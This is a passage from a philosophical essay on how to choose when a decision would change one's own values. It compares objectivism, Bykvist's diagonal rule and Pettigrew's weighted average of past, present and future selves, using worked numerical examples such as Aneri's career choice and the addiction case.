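All these difficulties would look different if there were a single correct answer about what is valuable. Pettigrew calls someone who believes there is one an objectivist, and names the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as a defender of a similar view. For the objectivist, a person's values are opinions about what is objectively valuable. When a new father says that holding his baby taught him the importance of family, the objectivist takes him to be claiming that he discovered a fact about value, and he may be right or wrong.

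Pettigrew illustrates the view with Effie, who is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She considers it equally likely that the true value of an army career is 9 or 1, and is sure that civilian life is worth 5. Her present utility for enlisting is the average of the two possibilities:

(0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 1) = 5

She is unsure how much an army career is worth, much as someone might be unsure whether it will rain on Saturday. By the age of thirty she will have a firm opinion, and her choice won't affect which one. If she becomes 90 per cent confident that the higher figure, 9, is right, she will value an army career at (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 1) = 8.2. If she becomes 90 per cent confident in the lower figure, 1, she will value it at 1.8. She thinks these outcomes equally likely, and they average 5, the value she gives enlisting today. So it makes no difference whether she decides by her present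 values or by the average of those she expects to have.

The objectivist can also explain when to ignore a later self. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can make a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now but knows that once retired he will want his children to have the money. If he thinks this change will be irrational, he can disregard it, just as someone who has taken magic mushrooms can disregard the fact that she will soon be confident she is floating in outer space. By the same test, Aneri's future enthusiasm for conformity should influence her only if police work would teach her something about its value, not if she would merely absorb her colleagues' opinions.

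### Several reasonable answers

Fernando's partner Franklin is a harder case. He now thinks it is better to support health charities than educational ones, but he knows that by retirement he will think the opposite. He considers both opinions reasonable and expects to move from one to the other without being irrational. He therefore can't dismiss his later opinion as a mistake, but since he won't have learned anything new, he has no obvious reason to adopt it either.

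If there is still one correct answer, Franklin can treat his later opinion as evidence. Pettigrew explains how with an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people judge a series of claims from the same evidence. On every claim nine of them are right and one is wrong, but nobody can predict which one. You are one of the ten and judge that a claim is true, so you are 90 per cent confident of it. You then ask one of the others at random, and she disagrees. There was a 10 per cent chance that you were wrong, in which case she was bound to disagree. There was also a 10 per cent chance (0.9 × 1/9) that you were right and happened to ask the person who was wrong. These are equally likely, so your confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If she had agreed, it would have risen to 100 per cent.

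The other nine people could be your own future selves. How far Franklin should move towards his later opinion then depends on how reliable he thinks each of his selves is. Once he has made this adjustment, he can decide by his present opinions. His older self has no grounds to complain, because both were trying to find out the same thing and Franklin has used everything either of them could tell him.

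This works only if there is one truth for them to find. If the two rankings of charities are equally correct, Franklin's later preference is no evidence that his present one is mistaken, and studying it more closely won't tell him which to follow. Pettigrew compares Franklin to a person who has to choose on behalf of a group. If everyone has the same goals, she can listen to their opinions and then make up her own mind without treating anyone unfairly. But if their goals differ and none is the correct one, she treats the others unfairly by listening politely and then pursuing her own. Franklin's older self could make the same complaint, so we still have to ask whose values should count.

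To prevent this, the objectivist has to claim that there are facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and whether a life spent in nature is better than one spent among books. There must also be facts about how much better, because calculating expected utility requires the size of the differences as well as the ranking. Pettigrew finds this extremely implausible, though he agrees that some things are objectively worse than others, such as the destruction of the world compared with a scratch on his little finger.

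A more modest objectivism could give answers only in the clear cases and accept that many others have no single answer. It would resemble the critical version of the present-aim theory, which rejects some desires outright. It might show that a contented addict is wrong about her life, which would correct one of the endorsement test's worst mistakes. But it wouldn't resolve the case of Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, who spent years wanting to be a musician and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If both lives are worth wanting, their objective value doesn't determine whether her old ambition should still count.

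## Should each life be judged only by the person who would lead it?

If both of Blandine's possible lives are worth wanting, she could judge each life by the preferences of the person who would lead it, instead of continuing to look for one set of preferences that can judge both. The musician she might become would rate the musician's life, the physicist would rate the physicist's, and Blandine would choose the life with the higher rating. Bykvist defends this approach. He arrives at it by showing that two attractive principles about well-being contradict each other.

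### Two principles that conflict

According to the first principle, which Bykvist calls World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. Favouring something takes more than preferring it to its absence. For example, most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they feel neutral about not having one. If such preferences were enough, a person could improve her life just by forming more of them and having them satisfied.

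According to the second principle, Dominance, one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. This seems hard to deny, because neither of the people she might become would prefer the other life.

If we swap the two numbers in the Sweden row of the career grid, the principles conflict. The fiddler still approves of both lives, but now she would rather have been a lecturer.

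| Judging self | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford self | 0 | −2 |
| Sweden self | 8 | 6 |

The Oxford self is neutral towards her own life and the Sweden self favours hers, so by the first principle life in Oxford is not good for her and life in Sweden is. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for her than one that is, so life in Oxford is not better for her. But both selves prefer Oxford. The Oxford self gives it 0 and Sweden −2, while the Sweden self gives it 8 and Sweden 6. Dominance therefore implies that life in Oxford is better for her. Together, the principles imply that life in Oxford both is and is not better for her than life in Sweden.

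This proof uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether each self favours her own life, so it doesn't assume that a 6 from one self means the same as a 6 from the other. Someone who thinks two possible selves can't share a scale therefore still has to give up one of the principles.

Dominance also causes trouble without any help from the first principle. Suppose a person could lead any of three lives, A, B and C, and that her preferences would depend on which she led:

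| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

She would prefer A to B whichever of the two lives she led, so by Dominance A is better for her than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Although each of her possible selves has a consistent ranking, the ranking that Dominance produces is cyclic, so no life is best for her.

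### Ways out that Bykvist rejects

We can remove the contradiction by relativising the judgments, so that life in Oxford is good relative to the Sweden self's attitudes and not good relative to the Oxford self's. But this only restates what is in the grid and doesn't answer the philosopher's question of which life would be good for her.

She might instead defer to her actual preferences. But in the original career case these depend on where she goes, so she would have to choose before she could consult them. A variant judges every life she might have led by the preferences of the person who really exists. This gives a fixed answer, but if she became a lecturer, it judges the life she would have led as a fiddler by a lecturer's tastes, however different she would have been. It also gives no answer when parents compare two lives for a child they never conceived, because that child has no actual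 preferences.

Economists, and philosophers influenced by them, often want to drop the first principle and work with comparisons alone. Bykvist answers with the example of a person who could lead either of two lives. She would rate both lives at −20 if she led the first, and both at 20 if she led the second. Each self is indifferent between the lives, so the comparisons suggest that they are equally good for her, even though she would detest the first life if she led it and love the second if she led that one.

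Adding up the columns fails in the same case, because both columns total zero. If every possible self scores every life, a new option can also reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose two selves each give the first life 0 and the second life 20, so the second is clearly better. A third life then becomes available, and the self who would lead it gives the first life 50 and the second only 5. The first life now beats the second by 50 to 45 because of the scores of someone who would lead neither. Bricker, who considers a similar proposal, objects that his possible selves include one for every mistake he might have made, and he sees no reason to care what they would think of his life.

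Finally, one could take a person's rating of her own life and subtract regret, measured by how far that rating falls below the one she gives the life she ranks highest. If she rates her life 20 but can imagine a blissful one she rates 100, her life would score 20 − 80 = −60. It would count as bad for her even though she loves it, and even if nobody could have given her the blissful one.

### The diagonal rule

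What remains is the diagonal of the grid. On Bykvist's diagonal rule, life A is better for a person than life B if and only if

U_A(A) > U_B(B)

Under this rule, a life is good for her if the self who leads it gives it a positive number, bad if the number is negative, and neutral if it is zero. In the grid that produced the contradiction, Sweden gets 6 and Oxford gets 0, so Sweden is better, although both selves prefer Oxford. The rule therefore keeps the first principle and gives up Dominance. It can't rank lives in a circle, because it assigns each life a single number. Its answer also doesn't depend on which life she ends up leading.

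Giving up Dominance means ignoring the 8 that the Sweden self gives to Oxford. Bykvist thinks this is right, because a person's feelings about a life she never leads have no bearing on how good that life would be for her. The fiddler may picture Oxford fondly, but moving there would make her neutral about it, so in neither life would she live in Oxford and value it at 8. Bykvist had reached the same conclusion about prudent choice in his earlier article on changing selves.

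Bricker's 1980 paper contains a version of the rule, with an argument that applies directly to the endorsement test. It involves a pill that would make you the willing slave of a wicked master. Your life would be miserable by your own standards, but the pill would also make you prefer whatever actually happens to anything that could have happened instead. With invented numbers, you might rate your life as a slave at −5 and the free life you gave up at −10 after taking the pill, whereas without it you would have rated your free life at 5. You would then endorse your choice, in the sense of ranking it above the alternative, but the diagonal rule rejects it because −5 is lower than 5.

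Bricker thinks people confuse the two approaches because "his preferences were better satisfied" is ambiguous. It can mean that a man's actual preferences favour his actual life over the alternatives, or that he is more satisfied with his life than he would have been with another, judging each life by the preferences he would have while living it. Bricker prefers the second reading, and illustrates it with a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. The man hates the country and would rather drive a taxi in New York. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and he would be much more satisfied with his life than he would have been as a taxi driver. Bricker concludes that moving is the prudent choice.

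The rule is less convincing when the two selves are stages of one life. Bykvist has since extended it to such cases, and Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against the extension. Someone who loves grapes now but will dislike them in old age probably doesn't care whether her older self eats any, so it is natural to let each self judge only her own time. But a young adventurer may mind that she will later lead a quiet life. Moreno finds it arbitrary to ignore this when judging how well her youth is going, since the quiet old age she dislikes will actually happen. This objection is weaker against the rule for alternative lives, because if the philosopher moves to Sweden, no Oxford self exists whose wishes her move could frustrate.

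### Does it matter if one would rather have had the other life?

McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with Bykvist that a person should create whichever future self would have the higher well-being, but doubts that a self's well-being depends only on her attitude to her own life. He discusses a man who would hate his life if he married and love it if he stayed single, but would prefer being married in both cases. Bykvist finds it obvious that the man should stay single. McKerlie suspects that this judgment may rest on an assumption that comparative preferences have no weight when set against whether a person likes or hates the life they have.

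McKerlie also describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to his best ideas. The regret seems to make some difference to how well his life has gone.

Bykvist agrees that the regret matters, but thinks the number on the diagonal already includes it. That number measures the man's attitude to his life as a whole, including both the career and the regret, so subtracting more for regret would count it twice.

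The other suggestion is that a frustrated preference is bad for a person even if it causes no unpleasant feeling. Bykvist replies with the example of a woman who leads the life she ranks highest among many. She prefers the second-best life to the third and the third to the fourth, and since she leads none of them, all these preferences go unfulfilled, but this can hardly make her life worse. One could instead count only the lack of a life the person ranks above her own, but Bykvist asks how this can harm someone who feels no regret about it. Such a person misses out on something good, but he denies that this is itself bad.

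His answer about regret is persuasive, because a rating of a whole life should reflect the feelings in it. His answer about preferences is harder to accept when the diagonal numbers are equal. In one of his grids, the first self rates the two lives 5 and 2, and the second rates them 10 and 5. Each self rates her own life 5, so the lives tie under the rule, although both selves would choose the first life. Even if Dominance is used only to break ties, by following the selves' shared preference, the ranking can become circular again. If the three selves with the circular rankings all rated their own lives 5, the tie-breaker would make A better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

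### Changing the world or changing one's wants

The diagonal rule corrects the endorsement test's mistake about the miserable slave, but not its mistake about the contented addict. In the grid for sobriety and addiction, it favors addiction by 12 to 10 and leaves out the −20 that the sober self gives to the addicted life. Bykvist can reply that he assumes from the start that the preferences in the grid are rational and autonomous. He can also reply that the rule can be limited to lives equally worthy of concern. Either condition might exclude the addict, but then the condition would protect her and the rule would contribute nothing.

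More generally, if each life is judged only by the person who would lead it, a person can raise her life's rating either by getting what she wants or by coming to want what she will get anyway. Bricker accepts both. He holds that people should, as a matter of prudence, make the world conform to their preferences and also make their preferences conform to the world.

This makes the complacency pill, which leaves people satisfied with whatever life they have, a serious problem for Bricker. He replies that he would doubt whether the permanently complacent person was still him. He argues that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death, so taking the pill would be a kind of suicide, and prudent only if every other future were terrible. He adds that identity may come in degrees, which a full theory would have to include in its calculations.

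The reply is plausible for a pill that replaces a whole personality, but the philosopher in Wyoming changes a lot too, and Bricker treats him as the same man. Richard Arneson imagined a pill that falls between these cases. It would take away his attachments to his family and friends, to philosophy and to mountain biking, and give him different desires that his life would satisfy better. Arneson thinks that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and he treats the case as an objection to measuring how good a life is by how well it satisfies the person's desires.

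Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, wants to avoid Arneson's conclusion and still reject the pill. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests and become one, or take a pill that will make her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. Suppose she would rate whichever life she led at 9. The diagonal rule then gives her no reason to prefer the tests, but Dorsey thinks it would be a mistake for her not to become an astronaut.

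Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, but he thinks her reasons come from the things that are good for her, not from how well off she would be. Being an astronaut is one of those things because she wants it. Being a pilot would become good for her only if she took the pill, and he holds that a fact can't count in favour of an action if it depends on her performing that action. So nothing counts in favour of taking the pill. Dorsey calls taking it "aprudent", meaning that prudence neither recommends nor forbids it, but he calls failing to become an astronaut imprudent.

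This explains why engineering one's own approval looks like cheating. But it also seems to imply that people never have a prudential reason to change what they want, and Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, gives cases where they plainly do. In one, a man badly wants to be taller but can't grow, so he would be much better off if he came to like his height. Dorsey considers a similar objection and suggests that gains in well-being might give weak reasons after all, enough to justify dropping a wish the person cares little about. But Yu's man cares a lot about his height, so weak reasons wouldn't be enough to justify the change.

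Heathwood (2024) argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* that adapting one's wants to the world is as prudent as adapting the world to one's wants. He suspects that people object to Faith's pill mainly because it is a pill. In his version, Faith would come to prefer being a pilot just by thinking about the decision a little longer. Dorsey's principle implies that she should avoid thinking longer, which is hard to believe.

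Heathwood also gives examples without the glamour of space travel. In one, a man called Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. It doesn't seem to matter whether he stops thinking now or carries on. In another, either of two drugs would cure Steven's severe depression. One would also make him love cold weather, and the other warm weather. He doesn't care about the weather now, and he will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota. He should obviously take the drug that makes him love the cold, although his only reason to choose it is a preference the drug would create.

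Steven's case strongly supports the diagonal rule because it shows that a preference can matter to a choice even if it will exist only because of that choice. But Steven has no present preference that the drug would override, and Riesen has only a trivial one. Faith would be giving up an ambition that has shaped her life, so Steven's and Riesen's cases don't show that she should be indifferent.

Yu tries to explain the difference without giving up the idea that prudence aims at well-being. Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out, such as desires to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid altering her mind artificially and to live a meaningful life. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and one of these hidden desires has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, for a total of 8. Taking the pill satisfies a new desire of strength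 5 but frustrates the hidden one, for a total of 5 − 3 = 2. Even if the pill also gave her an opposite desire of strength 3 and satisfied it, the total would rise only to 5. The two options would tie if the opposite desire had a strength of 6, twice that of the hidden one, and Yu accepts that prudence would then be neutral.

Yu's sums include a desire that Faith would lose if she took the pill. Bykvist's simple grid leaves it out because its attitudes are fixed. Bricker's version includes it, because he averages a person's ratings of her life over every moment of it, including those before the choice. Suppose Faith is halfway through her life and has always rated life as an astronaut at 9 and life as a pilot, after taking the pill, at 3. If she would rate either life at 9 from now on, the astronaut's average is 9 and the pilot's is (3 + 9) / 2 = 6. On Bricker's version, she should therefore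 take the tests. But if she had formed her ambition only last week, the two averages could be almost the same.

### Can two possible selves share a scale?

All these comparisons assume that a 9 from one possible self means as much as a 9 from another. The diagonal rule doesn't need this assumption for some choices. In Bykvist's example, the married self dislikes her life and the unmarried self likes hers, so staying single is better however we measure the strength of their attitudes. The same is true in the original career grid, where one self is neutral and the other is favourable. But when both selves favour their lives, as the sober and addicted selves do, we have to compare how strongly they favour them to apply the rule.

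Bykvist thinks people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests that how much someone favours her life can be defined as how strongly she prefers it to something she feels neutral about, so the comparison is between the strengths of two preferences. Bricker adds that comparing possible selves is no harder than comparing the same person at different ages, since a person can change as much within one life as two possible selves can differ.

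Baumann (2018) replies in *What Will Be Best for Me?* that Bricker and Bykvist assume, without showing, that these comparisons are possible. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. Whether she becomes a mother or stays childless, she will strongly prefer the life she has. Paul thinks someone like Simone can't know how she would feel. Baumann supposes that she knows everything there is to know, and argues that she still couldn't tell which life would be better for her, because there may be no fact about it.

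One standard way to put two people on a common scale scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Suppose Simone's life scores 0.78, and she then learns of a possibility she likes better than any she had considered. Her score might drop to 0.58 although nothing in her life has got worse. The score therefore measures her satisfaction only relative to a range of options, and her range as a mother would differ from her range if childless. Comparing the two scores would be like calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in a marathon.

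Baumann thinks measuring happiness instead of satisfied preferences would not help. One possible Simone might be capable of greater joy than the other, so the same event would take one close to her limit and leave the other well short of hers. One might distinguish five degrees of happiness and the other fifteen. They might also have different standards for a good life. Many people would say that Ludwig Wittgenstein had an unhappy life, but he reportedly called it wonderful at the end. If the mother and the childless woman each judge herself happier by her own legitimate standard, Baumann sees no further standard that could show which is right.

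He doesn't claim to have proved that comparison is impossible, and he accepts that one can still compare a good life with a miserable one. His argument about ranges of options is effective against the scale from 0 to 1. It is weaker against Bykvist's scale, which starts from a neutral attitude, because learning of a wonderful new possibility needn't change how much Simone prefers her life to something neutral. But Bykvist still needs a common unit for the strength of preferences, and his remark about Jane and Jake doesn't provide one.

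If no such unit exists, the diagonal rule can't rank two lives when the person leading each would favour it. Neither of Simone's options would be better, and Baumann argues that she couldn't treat them as equally good either. She might have to pick one without a reason. He reaches this result partly by setting aside what she wants now, arguing that she is choosing on behalf of her future self. The rule also wouldn't choose addiction, since the addict's 12 couldn't be compared with the sober self's 10. But it wouldn't choose sobriety either, because it gives no weight to the present self who dreads becoming an addict.

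## Can past, present and future selves each be given a weight?

Pettigrew proposes that a person treat herself as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves, and choose on the group's behalf. If she now dreads becoming an addict, he thinks her present view should count alongside the views of the people she might become. In a short summary from 2021, he describes the present self as having received the power to decide from an earlier self and as soon passing it on to a later one. Her decisions affect later selves, so she owes their values some consideration, though she may favour her own. She may also owe something to earlier selves who made sacrifices for her.

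### The weighted rule

The chooser first lists the ways each option might turn out, including how her own values would develop. For each of these possible lives she takes the local utilities of the selves who would exist in it, meaning how much each of them values that life, and averages them using weights that add up to 1. The average is the decision utility of that life. She then works out each option's expected utility from these averages and her present beliefs, and picks the option with the highest. In symbols, the value of option A is

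V(A) = Σ P(s if A) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here s is one way her life might go, and P is her present degree of belief. U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) are the values her successive selves in that life give it, and α₁ to αₙ are the weights given to those selves. Σ sums over all the ways her life might go.

She averages the values of her different selves but not their beliefs. Like Franklin, whose view of charities will change, she can rely on her own best estimate of the facts without being unfair to her other selves, but it would be unfair to them to rely on her own values alone.

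### Why average utilities?

A committee often votes by ranking its options, and a person's selves could do the same. But Pettigrew objects that rankings leave out how strongly each self feels. Suppose three selves value one career at 10, 4 and 7, and another at 1, 5 and 3. The first career has the higher average, 7 to 3. If they had instead valued the first at 5, 1 and 6, and the second at 4, 10 and 4, the second would have had the higher average, 6 to 4. Yet each self ranks the careers the same way in both cases, so a method that used only rankings would give the same answer in both.

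Averaging the selves' expected utilities would take account of how strong their preferences are, but Pettigrew rejects this too, because people can agree for opposite reasons. Isaak and Jeremy both prefer Silvio's restaurant to Thai Garden. Isaak would love Thai Garden's chicken curry but is 90 per cent sure that it is serving vegetables. Jeremy is 90 per cent sure that it is serving chicken, which he likes slightly less than what Silvio's would serve in that case. If we average their beliefs and their utilities separately, chicken and vegetables become equally likely, and Thai Garden has an expected utility of 4, compared with 2.5 for Silvio's. Pettigrew accepts this result because he thinks a group should combine its members' reasons before drawing a conclusion.

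His argument for using a weighted average is that a compromise should not be further from anyone's values than it needs to be. Suppose Omar values the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, Pepijn values them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. A compromise that values the cinema at 6 and darts at 1 would be poor, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three people's values. A theorem shows that if we measure distance in a straight line, as between points on a map, any compromise that isn't a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to everyone's values, while no weighted average has such an alternative.

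The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A person who gives all the weight to her present self follows only her present preferences, and one who judges each life only by the preferences of the self who would lead it follows the diagonal rule. Pettigrew's theory is a distinct alternative only if several selves get some weight.

### Aneri and the addict

Aneri's choice between police and conservation work shows how much the weights matter. In Pettigrew's numbers, her past and present selves value life as a police officer at 2 and life as a conservation officer at 6. Conservation work wouldn't change her, so it scores 6 whatever the weights. If she joined the police, her later self would value that life at 18. Let w be the weight she gives to this later self, which leaves 1 − w for the others. The police life is then worth

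(1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w

This is more than 6 only if w is more than 1/4, so she should join the police only if her future police self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

More generally, suppose Aneri now values the life that would change her at m and the other life at n, and would later value the first at k. For the first life to score higher, her later self needs a weight of more than (n − m) / (k − m). If she now rated police work 3 and would later rate it only 7, her later self would need more than 75 per cent of the weight. If she would later rate it 100, about 3 per cent would be enough. A slight gain by her later standards therefore gives her little reason to abandon her present ones, but a huge gain can justify doing so.

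The same formula applies to the choice between sobriety and addiction, if the chooser now has the sober self's values. She rates the sober life 10 and the addicted life −20, but would rate the addicted life 12 if she became addicted. The threshold is (10 + 20) / (12 + 20), or 15/16, so she should stay sober unless her addicted self gets more than 15/16 of the weight.

This protection comes entirely from her present horror of addiction. Someone who now rated the sober life 6 and the addicted life 5 should choose addiction if her addicted self got more than 1/7 of the weight. A stronger drug could also undermine the protection by making the addicted self rate her life at 200, which would lower the original threshold from 15/16 to about 14 per cent.

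These calculations treat the future as a single self, but people usually choose careers early, when most of their selves are still to come. Suppose Aneri ignored her past, counted one self for each of the next forty years, and gave her present self ten times the weight of each later one. The later selves would still have 40/50, or 80 per cent, of the total weight. That would be enough to favour joining the police, but not enough to favour taking the original drug.

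### What could set the weights?

Pettigrew thinks rationality rules out very few weights. He discusses what a person might consider when setting them, and draws on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about selves we are more closely connected to.

Giving every self the same weight makes adapting to bad circumstances too attractive. Suppose an activist can either reform an oppressive society or adapt to it. All her selves would value the reformed society at 5. Her past and present selves value the oppressive one at 2, but her future self would value it at 12 if she adapted. With equal weights, the oppressive society scores (2 + 2 + 12) / 3, or about 5.3, which is higher than 5, so she should adapt. Pettigrew finds such a conclusion monstrous. He thinks someone who gave up her values so easily would seem to have sold out, even where nobody is oppressed.

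He therefore suggests giving a self less weight the further its values are from the chooser's present ones. Only values that bear on the choice count, so Aneri can ignore how much a later self would like to see George Eliot as prime minister. The Russian nobleman's wife seems to apply a similar standard if she refuses to let her middle-aged husband release her from her promise.

Memories, beliefs and character also connect a person's selves, and these connections usually weaken with time. This could justify caring more about next week than about a week in thirty years. Pettigrew doubts that the chance of dying first explains much of such preferences, though people often give it as the reason. If that were the reason, someone who prefers one block of chocolate today to two in a week, and values each block equally, would need to think she had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

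Past selves may deserve some weight because of the sacrifices they made. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up time for painting and country walks to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for her to let this decide the matter. Blandine, the would-be musician who now prefers physics, has likewise benefited from her younger selves, who stayed in to practise and study when they could have been with friends. Without them she would not have a university place. Pettigrew concludes that she ought to give their values at least some weight, and more if they made greater sacrifices.

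He limits this duty to benefits that are just and to genuine sacrifices. A man who does favours in order to be repaid has made an investment, and nobody has to give his preferences any weight. The restriction stops people from using favours to gain influence over others, but it weakens Blandine's case. If her younger selves practised because they wanted to become musicians, they were hoping for a return, and by this standard she owes them nothing. They made a sacrifice only if they worked to give her a free choice, but then it is unclear why she should favour music.

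### When the choice affects the weights

If the weights depend on how similar or connected the selves are, they also depend on which work Aneri chooses, because police work would change her and conservation work would not. The rule allows for this by letting each possible life have its own set of weights.

This can limit the influence of very high future utilities. With Aneri's present ratings of 2 and 6, taking the job scores as well as refusing it if her later self gets half the weight and would value police work at 10, a quarter if at 18, or an eighth if at 34. But a higher rating may require a more thorough change of values, which would reduce the later self's weight. If Aneri gave her later self 40 per cent of the weight in the first case, 20 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, she would refuse the job every time. The same reasoning might not support taking a drug that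 would make an addict adore her life.

Letting the weights vary can also produce strange advice. Suppose a person is choosing between two careers, and the second would leave her with much weaker connections to her later self:

| Career | Value to present self | Value to later self in that career | Weight of later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Second | 5 | 11 | 0.2 |

The first career scores (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 10) = 8.8, and the second scores (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 11) = 6.2. The rule favours the first, although she now prefers the second and would value the second more once she was in it than she would value the first once she was in that. The second scores lower only because most of its weight goes to her present self, who values it less than her future self would. She could avoid this by using the same weights for both careers, but the weights would no longer reflect how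 much each career would change her.

### Putting different selves on one scale

These sums are meaningful only if a 6 from one self represents as much value as a 6 from another. Pettigrew measures a single self's utilities by the risks she would take. Suppose we score her best outcome 10 and her worst 0. If she is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, the third outcome is worth 6 to her. But we chose the 10 and the 0 arbitrarily, so we can't use this method to compare her scale with another self's.

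The choice of scale can change the decision. The police self's scale would represent her preferences just as well if we added 10 to every number on it. But her rating of police work would rise from 18 to 28, and the weight she needs would fall from 25 to about 15 per cent.

A simple remedy is to normalise the scales by giving every self's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. Baumann objected that a person's score could then fall merely because she learned of something better. Pettigrew gives the opposite case of Michael, who imagines worse and worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the outcome scored 0, which raises the scores of other outcomes, including eating a lemon ice cream. Yet Michael can't make ice cream more valuable to himself by thinking about torture. A defender of normalising could point to people who report much the same well-being after a calamity as before it, perhaps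 because they now compare their lives with something worse. Pettigrew thinks this comparison may explain the scores they report, but finds it much less plausible that they value their lives more.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining being each of them and ranking the results. Aneri could try this with her own selves, but Paul thinks people lack the insight into a changed self that this requires. She might instead base the comparison on something that both selves value equally, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Pettigrew replies that a self's utilities apply to complete outcomes. If Aneri comes to value police work more, she will also place a higher value on a life with both police work and ice cream.

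His own solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose Aneri now values police work at 2 and work as a national park ranger at 18. If she judges that her valuation of police work would rise by as much as the gap between the two, her later self must value it at 18. A second comparison of this kind, for another outcome, then fixes both the zero and the unit of her later scale. Comparing differences is easier than judging the absolute strength of a desire. But Aneri must still compare how two selves value something, so the solution won't persuade anyone who shares Baumann's doubt that any facts make such comparisons right or wrong.

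### How much detail should a description include?

The rule's advice can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew gives an example in which he could adopt a girl called Sophie. He values not adopting at 1 throughout. He now thinks Sophie is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert, and values being her parent at 2 either way. In five years he will be 75 per cent confident about which she is. He will then value being her parent at 6 if she has the temperament he thinks likelier and at −10 if she has the other, which gives an expected value of (0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × −10) = 2. After ten years his beliefs and values will have changed again, but the expected value will still be 2. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, so the rule recommends adopting.

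Suppose he treats having an introverted daughter and having an extroverted one as separate outcomes, and uses his present 50–50 odds throughout. The values of his five-year self contribute (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −10) = −2, those of his ten-year self contribute 0 on average, and those of his present self contribute 2. With equal weights, adopting scores 0, so he should not adopt.

The answers differ because the simpler description relies on what each later self will believe, while the detailed one relies only on present beliefs. But the example keeps the odds at 50–50 even in futures where he has evidence about Sophie's temperament. If that evidence is good, Sophie will usually have the temperament he then thinks more likely, and the detailed calculation also gives 2 once he allows for this. The conflict is more serious for someone who doesn't trust what her later selves will believe, such as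 a parent who expects to become deluded about a child's talents.

Pettigrew proposes using a description detailed enough to cover everything any of the person's selves would care about. If those selves cared only about pleasure and pain, for instance, adding the number of stars in the universe to the description would change nothing. This removes the ambiguity, but someone facing a transformative choice may not know what her later selves will care about, and so may not know how much detail to include.

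### Can shifting weights cost a person money?

If someone always gives extra weight to her present self, her decisions will change as her present self changes. Two days into police training, Aneri might prefer a future with some independence at work, but years later she might prefer one with less. Reversals like this can cost money, as when Arntzenius's customer paid to change a drinks order and then paid to change it back.

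The philosopher Arif Ahmed criticises Parfit's idea that people may care less about selves to whom they are less connected, because it can lead to such losses. Connections fade quickly at first and then slowly. A person shares many more passing memories with her self a minute from now than with her self an hour from now, but an extra hour makes almost no difference to how many she shares with her self a year from now. She may therefore prefer one block of chocolate today to two tomorrow, but two blocks in a year and a day to one in a year. When the year is up, she will want the single block immediately and may pay to change her earlier choice.

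Pettigrew accepts that such a person is exploitable but denies that this makes her irrational. He argues that she has no particular reason to expect anyone to offer her exactly the trades that would exploit her, and that different preferences would not always serve her better. In his example, someone prefers a ticket to the musical *Hamilton* in the morning and one to *In the Heights* in the afternoon, and could end up paying for both changes. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have avoided the loss. But if she had only been able to choose in the morning, that preference would have led her to choose the show that her actual morning preferences ranked lower.

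He contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs, such as being 90 per cent sure that someone is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent sure that they are under six feet. Some consistent set of beliefs would do better than these on average across the bets a person might face, however the facts turned out. When a person's values change, we have no fixed standard for making the same comparison.

This is a good defence of someone whose tastes change, but it is less convincing in the case of chocolate, where every self wants more and values each block equally. Ahmed's argument relies on a sequence of choices that can leave the person with less chocolate on both of two later days than she could have had, which all her selves would consider worse. She could prevent such reversals by fixing her weights for life, but Pettigrew sees no principled way to do that except by making them equal. She would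 then have to give selves fifty years away as much weight as her present self, and might feel that her decisions were no longer her own.

### The risk of becoming someone else

In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) objects to measuring utilities by gambles when a choice could transform the chooser. The method assumes that a chance of getting something is valuable only because of what one might get. But if nothing could go wrong, climbing a mountain would be a different experience, and many climbers would value it less. Winning a raffle can be pleasing even when the prize is worthless, because winning was unlikely.

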